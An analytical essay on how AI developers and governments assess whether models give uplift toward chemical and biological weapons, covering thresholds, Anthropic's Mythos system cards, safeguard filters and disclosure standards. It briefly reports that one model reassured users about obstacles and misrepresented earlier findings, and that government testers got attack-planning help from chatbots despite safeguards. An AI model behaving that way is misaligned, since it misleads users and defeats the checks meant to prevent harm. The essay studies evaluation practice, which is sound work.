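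The most revealing people to test may be those who have a chemistry degree but lack experience with a particular type of reaction. They can handle glassware safely, which removes the main objection to having novices do laboratory work, and they still have plenty to learn. Because trained people differ widely in skill, each participant could prepare one harmless compound with a model and another without it, in random order. Researchers could weigh the product and test its purity, then compare those results with blind scores for the written plans.

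## How do developers and governments turn these results into decisions?

Developers use a study's estimate to help decide whether to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards. Most large developers follow roughly the same process. They set a threshold in advance, gather evidence, judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, choose safeguards to match, and test again when the model or the safeguards change. Uplift studies are only part of the evidence, and much of the disagreement is about whether the evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold.

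Suppose a chemistry study estimates an uplift of 6 points with a standard error of 4, and the company's threshold is 10 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2 to 14, so the company can't show whether the model has crossed the threshold. If every value seemed equally likely before the study, there is about a 16 percent chance that the true uplift is above 10 points.

When test results don't settle whether a model has crossed the danger threshold, the decision depends on whether the company requires proof of danger before adding extra safeguards or proof of safety before leaving them out. One way to choose is to compare the harm each mistake would do. If wrongly leaving out safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as wrongly adding them, the company should add them whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above about 2 percent.

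Amazon's rule counted uplift as material only if the gain was large and statistically significant. For known weapons, Anthropic treats a model as over the threshold unless the company can confidently rule that out. Amazon's finding of no material uplift in chemistry is therefore compatible with Anthropic's more cautious verdict on its own models, since the two rules could give different verdicts even on the same model.

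### A precautionary label for known weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, quoted earlier, concerns known weapons, and a model meets it if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2 concerns the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1. Anthropic applies the label because Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models that already had it. The company also treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise make chemical or biological weapons.

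The summary at the front of the Mythos 5.1 card states that Anthropic judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed section describes this as a conservative assumption. Someone who reads only the summary could think that tests had shown these capabilities, when Anthropic had assumed them as a precaution.

Once the safeguards are in place, a company also has less reason to find out whether they were necessary. Anthropic says it may then spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold, and may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent harm, but it means the public may never learn how much some of the strongest models help people with chemistry.

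Frequent model releases make trials even harder. Anthropic published the Mythos 5.1 card on 1 September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, just under ten weeks later. In Hong and colleagues' biology trial, the laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks. A developer that wanted a trial of that length for every release would have to delay some releases or rely on results from an earlier model.

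### What Anthropic discloses about chemistry and biology

The CB-1 threshold covers "chemical and/or biological" weapons, so a model can cross it on biology alone. Crossing it therefore doesn't show that a model can help with chemical weapons. Most of the published evidence for Mythos 5.1 is about biology.

| Evidence in the Mythos 5.1 card | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings of uplift, from 0 to 4 | Two experts at about 3, one at 0 | Median of 2 |
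| Automated tests related to known weapons | None | Three |
| Automated tests related to novel weapons | None | Two |
| Team planning exercise | None | One |
| Scores for people with and without the model | None | None |

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long biological tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had defined as notable. On a set of virology questions, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. These results support the view that the model may have crossed CB-1, although they measure what the model can do by itself.

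The chemistry evidence consists mainly of the three expert ratings, and the card does not state what ratings would have changed the decision. Chemistry looks more worrying than biology because its median rating is higher (3 against 2), but with three raters, one changed opinion could reverse that. The card also reports, in a chapter on general capabilities, that Mythos 5.1 leads on Anthropic's organic chemistry benchmark, but the weapons assessment does not list this result as evidence.

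Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods and mentions them in its conclusions, but it publishes no scores from a group that worked without the model. It reports the scores of 57 people on one biological test, but only to compare them with the model's.

Concentrating on biology is reasonable because an infectious agent can spread far beyond the people first exposed, while the harm from a chemical release is more closely limited by the amount released. But this difference affects how bad an attack could be, not how much a model helps someone plan one. A company that groups both kinds of weapon under one threshold needs evidence on both before it can remove the label from either.

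Other readers have noticed the imbalance. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) listed the topic under the heading "Biological and Technically Also Chemical Weapons Production".

### From significant help to replacing scarce experts

The first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), a regular assessment of all the company's models, concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups trying to make novel weapons. It rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic decided not to apply the CB-2 label to Claude Mythos 5, a later and stronger model, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced groups.

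Anthropic also changed the threshold between its two 2026 risk reports, and the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" such groups, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give such groups significant uplift but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold.

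The new wording has some merit. An expert who uses a model to search the literature may save weeks, so "significant help" could describe almost any good research tool. A company can't use a threshold that every capable model passes to decide which models need special treatment. If a shortage of world-leading specialists prevents most groups from developing new weapons, it makes sense to ask whether a model can fill that gap.

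But a model can increase risk without replacing a specialist. Suppose ten groups already have a specialist, and each group has a 5 percent chance of success. A model that doubled their chances would add 0.5 expected successes. A model that gave five more groups the equivalent of a specialist would add only 0.25. The new threshold would cover the second model but might not cover the first, although the first adds twice as much risk in this example.

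Mowshowitz accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that route. He also expects developers to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, which weakens the original idea of committing to a response in advance. A company should be able to correct a badly written rule, and the correction is easier to trust if the company judges its current models under both the old and new wording. Anthropic's acknowledgement in August is a step towards this.

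It is also hard to measure whether a model can substitute for specialists. A direct test would compare generalists who have the model with specialists who don't, but in the 16-hour biology exercise that Anthropic and Frontier Design Group ran for Mythos 5.1, all five teams had the model. Two teams included specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

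Anthropic agreed with its partner that the generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario. If the model didn't make the specialists perform worse, the generalists with the model probably did about as well as the specialists would have done alone. The model therefore seems to have substituted for specialist expertise, at least on one written task with five teams. However, the specialists were not necessarily among the world's leading experts, and a written strategy omits most of what a project needs.

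Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 because several methods had revealed weaknesses in the model. It rarely produced new ideas, reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it, sometimes misrepresented earlier findings, and made plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff. Anthropic still gave Mythos 5.1 the same restrictions on biological research as Mythos 5, which are wider than those on weaker models. The safeguards therefore depended less on the formal verdict than the wording of the threshold might suggest.

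### How outsiders judged the Mythos decisions

Outside reviewers who had only the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed CB-2. They criticized the decision for relying heavily on the subjective opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed chemistry. They also objected that Anthropic reported no independent check of its chemical and biological conclusions, although METR had tested the model's ability to do AI research. They wanted more experts, new automated tests and an outside assessor with access to the unpublished data.

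Anthropic ran a larger exercise for its next model, Mythos 5.2, though this criticism may not be the reason. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two scenarios with 16 participants each, while the earlier exercise had nine. One scenario concerned rare-earth elements, so the exercise no longer covered only biology.

Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is about 7.5 times the 16 hours participants had.

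These are untested estimates of what people would have achieved without the model. The participants had just done two days' worth of work relying on the model, which may have made working without it look harder than it was. The graders also estimated how long it would take to reproduce work of limited quality, since no submission in the quoted results scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Having a few teams work without the model for 15 days would have tested the estimate.

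Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 but asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it. The question is fair because the results improved without changing the verdict. If the company hasn't set a limit in advance, each modest improvement can look too small to matter, as in the drift between successive models described earlier.

### How safeguards change the decision

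CB-1 is a judgement about a model's ability, so a developer can make more than one release decision about the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and organisations have to apply to use it. An uplift study of Mythos would measure roughly how much help a user could get from Fable if its safeguards failed.

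Safeguards are hard to set because the same question can come from a chemist or from someone with harmful aims. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure that came from research on snake venom. It adds that sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

If malicious conversations are rare, even an accurate filter will block more innocent conversations than malicious ones. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are malicious, and a filter blocks 95 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It blocks 95 malicious conversations and 9,999 innocent ones, so about 99 percent of its blocks are mistakes.

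Developers therefore adjust safeguards after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce these mistakes, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The percentage alone doesn't show whether protection became weaker. In the invented example, a better filter could make 85 percent fewer blocks and still stop every malicious conversation the old one stopped. To judge the change, readers would also need to know how many dangerous requests get through.

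A safeguard that works in tests may also be switched off on some platforms. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. An automated search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

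Anthropic changed its February rating for known weapons from very low to low because it had learned that a safeguard it relied on was missing and that similar faults might exist elsewhere. The models had not become more capable, and the company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real risk. An uplift study of any size would not have found the missing safeguard.

### Beam and the problem of irreversible release

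Reflection can't recall downloaded copies of Beam, the open-weight model described in the November 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report*. A later study could improve the company's next release decision, but it couldn't reverse the release of Beam.

The report judges Beam's risk largely against other open-weight models. This comparison suits the release decision, but it can drift in the same way from one model to the next.

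The evidence for chemistry is the 408-question multiple-choice benchmark, on which the compared models scored between 58.6 and 78.2 percent. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among four options, the models knew about 45 to 71 percent of the answers. The test can therefore show real differences in knowledge. With this many questions, chance alone usually produces a gap of less than about 6 points between two models, and the best and worst models were almost 20 points apart.

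A result like this can support the narrow claim that a new model is no more accurate about this kind of chemistry than models people already have. It can also help a developer decide which models need closer testing. A very low score would be mildly reassuring, because a model that gets the facts wrong can't explain them reliably.

Even if two models score equally on a set of short questions, the comparison can't show that they would help people equally. One might be better at spotting a faulty plan or at working out what a confused beginner meant to ask. Beam is built for long tasks that involve reasoning and using software, and short questions test little of that. If its advantage over older open-weight models lies in such tasks, the comparison could miss the main way it adds uplift.

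In the same report, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests across categories of harm and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. These figures describe the model as Reflection released it. They are weaker evidence about an open-weight model than about a hosted one, because the developer does not control how people run or modify their copies. A small study of novices planning an everyday synthesis, some with Beam and others with an existing open-weight model, would give more direct evidence about the risk than either figure.

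### What other developers and governments report

OpenAI's framework defines its "High" level by how much a model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021. Measuring this directly requires comparing novices who use the model with novices who have only the 2021 tools, which a model's test score can't do. Google's expert review of its Gemini models measures the accuracy of their answers and also lacks a comparison group working without the model. People using either kind of result therefore have to infer how much the model helps.

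Anthropic discloses little about chemistry, but Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found more information on model comparisons, and on test questions that had leaked into training data, than in the OpenAI and Google cards it reviewed. The analysis also noted that some of Anthropic's headline results depend on private testing methods that outsiders can't reproduce, which is common in the industry.

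Governments mostly depend on these company assessments, and California's law lets developers choose the method. Governments can add information that a trial can't provide, such as who might want a weapon. Anthropic explained its caution about biology partly by citing the 2026 threat assessment, in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological programmes.

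In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that its testers had obtained feasible attack-planning information from four leading chatbots. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions no group working without AI, so the result is evidence about safeguards rather than uplift.

### STREAM and the missing details

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard so that readers could judge the quality of chemical and biological tests from a developer's own report. Under the standard, developers should report what threat a test is relevant to, how they built and scored it, how the testers got the model to perform well, what the model scored, what people or other systems scored, and how the results affected the conclusion. They should also say what results would have overturned that conclusion, which is essentially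 what Mowshowitz asked about Mythos 5.2.

The researchers complained that model reports often leave out the details needed to tell why a model did badly. The Mythos 5.1 card does fairly well on this point. Anthropic explains that most participants used an earlier version without the usual safeguards, along with web search and research tools. It also includes the rating scale and warns that this version may have shown some weaknesses more strongly than the final model. For chemistry, though, it doesn't report how long the experts worked or whether they all considered the same scenario, so readers can't tell what led to the rating of 0.

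STREAM's first version focuses on benchmarks, so it suits Beam's multiple-choice test better than an uplift trial. A report on a trial also needs details about the participants, such as how researchers formed the groups and how many people dropped out. A developer could follow STREAM and still not show how much its model helps people.

### Secrecy and outside checking

Developers have good reason to withhold more than test tasks and scoring guides. A detailed list of a model's mistakes would help a reviewer, but a malicious user could also learn from it which advice to distrust. Even a ranking of models by how much they help could let someone pick the most helpful one, and the Government Accountability Office did not disclose which chatbot had produced which result.

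These reasons don't apply to the number of chemistry participants or the average scores with and without a model. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a study that found little uplift was careful or just too small to detect any.

Companies also have an interest in the verdict, since a stricter one can delay a release or make a product less useful. Anthropic's disclosure of the missing filters suggests it is willing to publish embarrassing information. But the public learned of the gap only after the company found it and chose to report it, which shows how little outsiders can discover by themselves.

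Developers don't always have to withhold everything about a sensitive event. Anthropic published a review, written by its own model Mythos 5, of the company's August report. The review criticised Anthropic for removing one incident entirely when it could have printed a less specific account. That incident concerned the behaviour of AI models rather than chemistry, but the same approach could work for an uplift study. A developer could describe the target compound in general terms and still print the group sizes and scores.

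When some of the evidence has to stay private, an outside assessor can read all of it and publish a conclusion. This works only if the assessor has relevant expertise, can ask further questions and may disagree in public. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the risk reports. According to The Next Web and Mowshowitz, it had not requested one for the August report.

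METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. It published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and it described its review process and how the two versions differed. A chemist who reviewed an unpublished uplift study could do the same, so that readers would know what the reviewer objected to and what the company changed in response.
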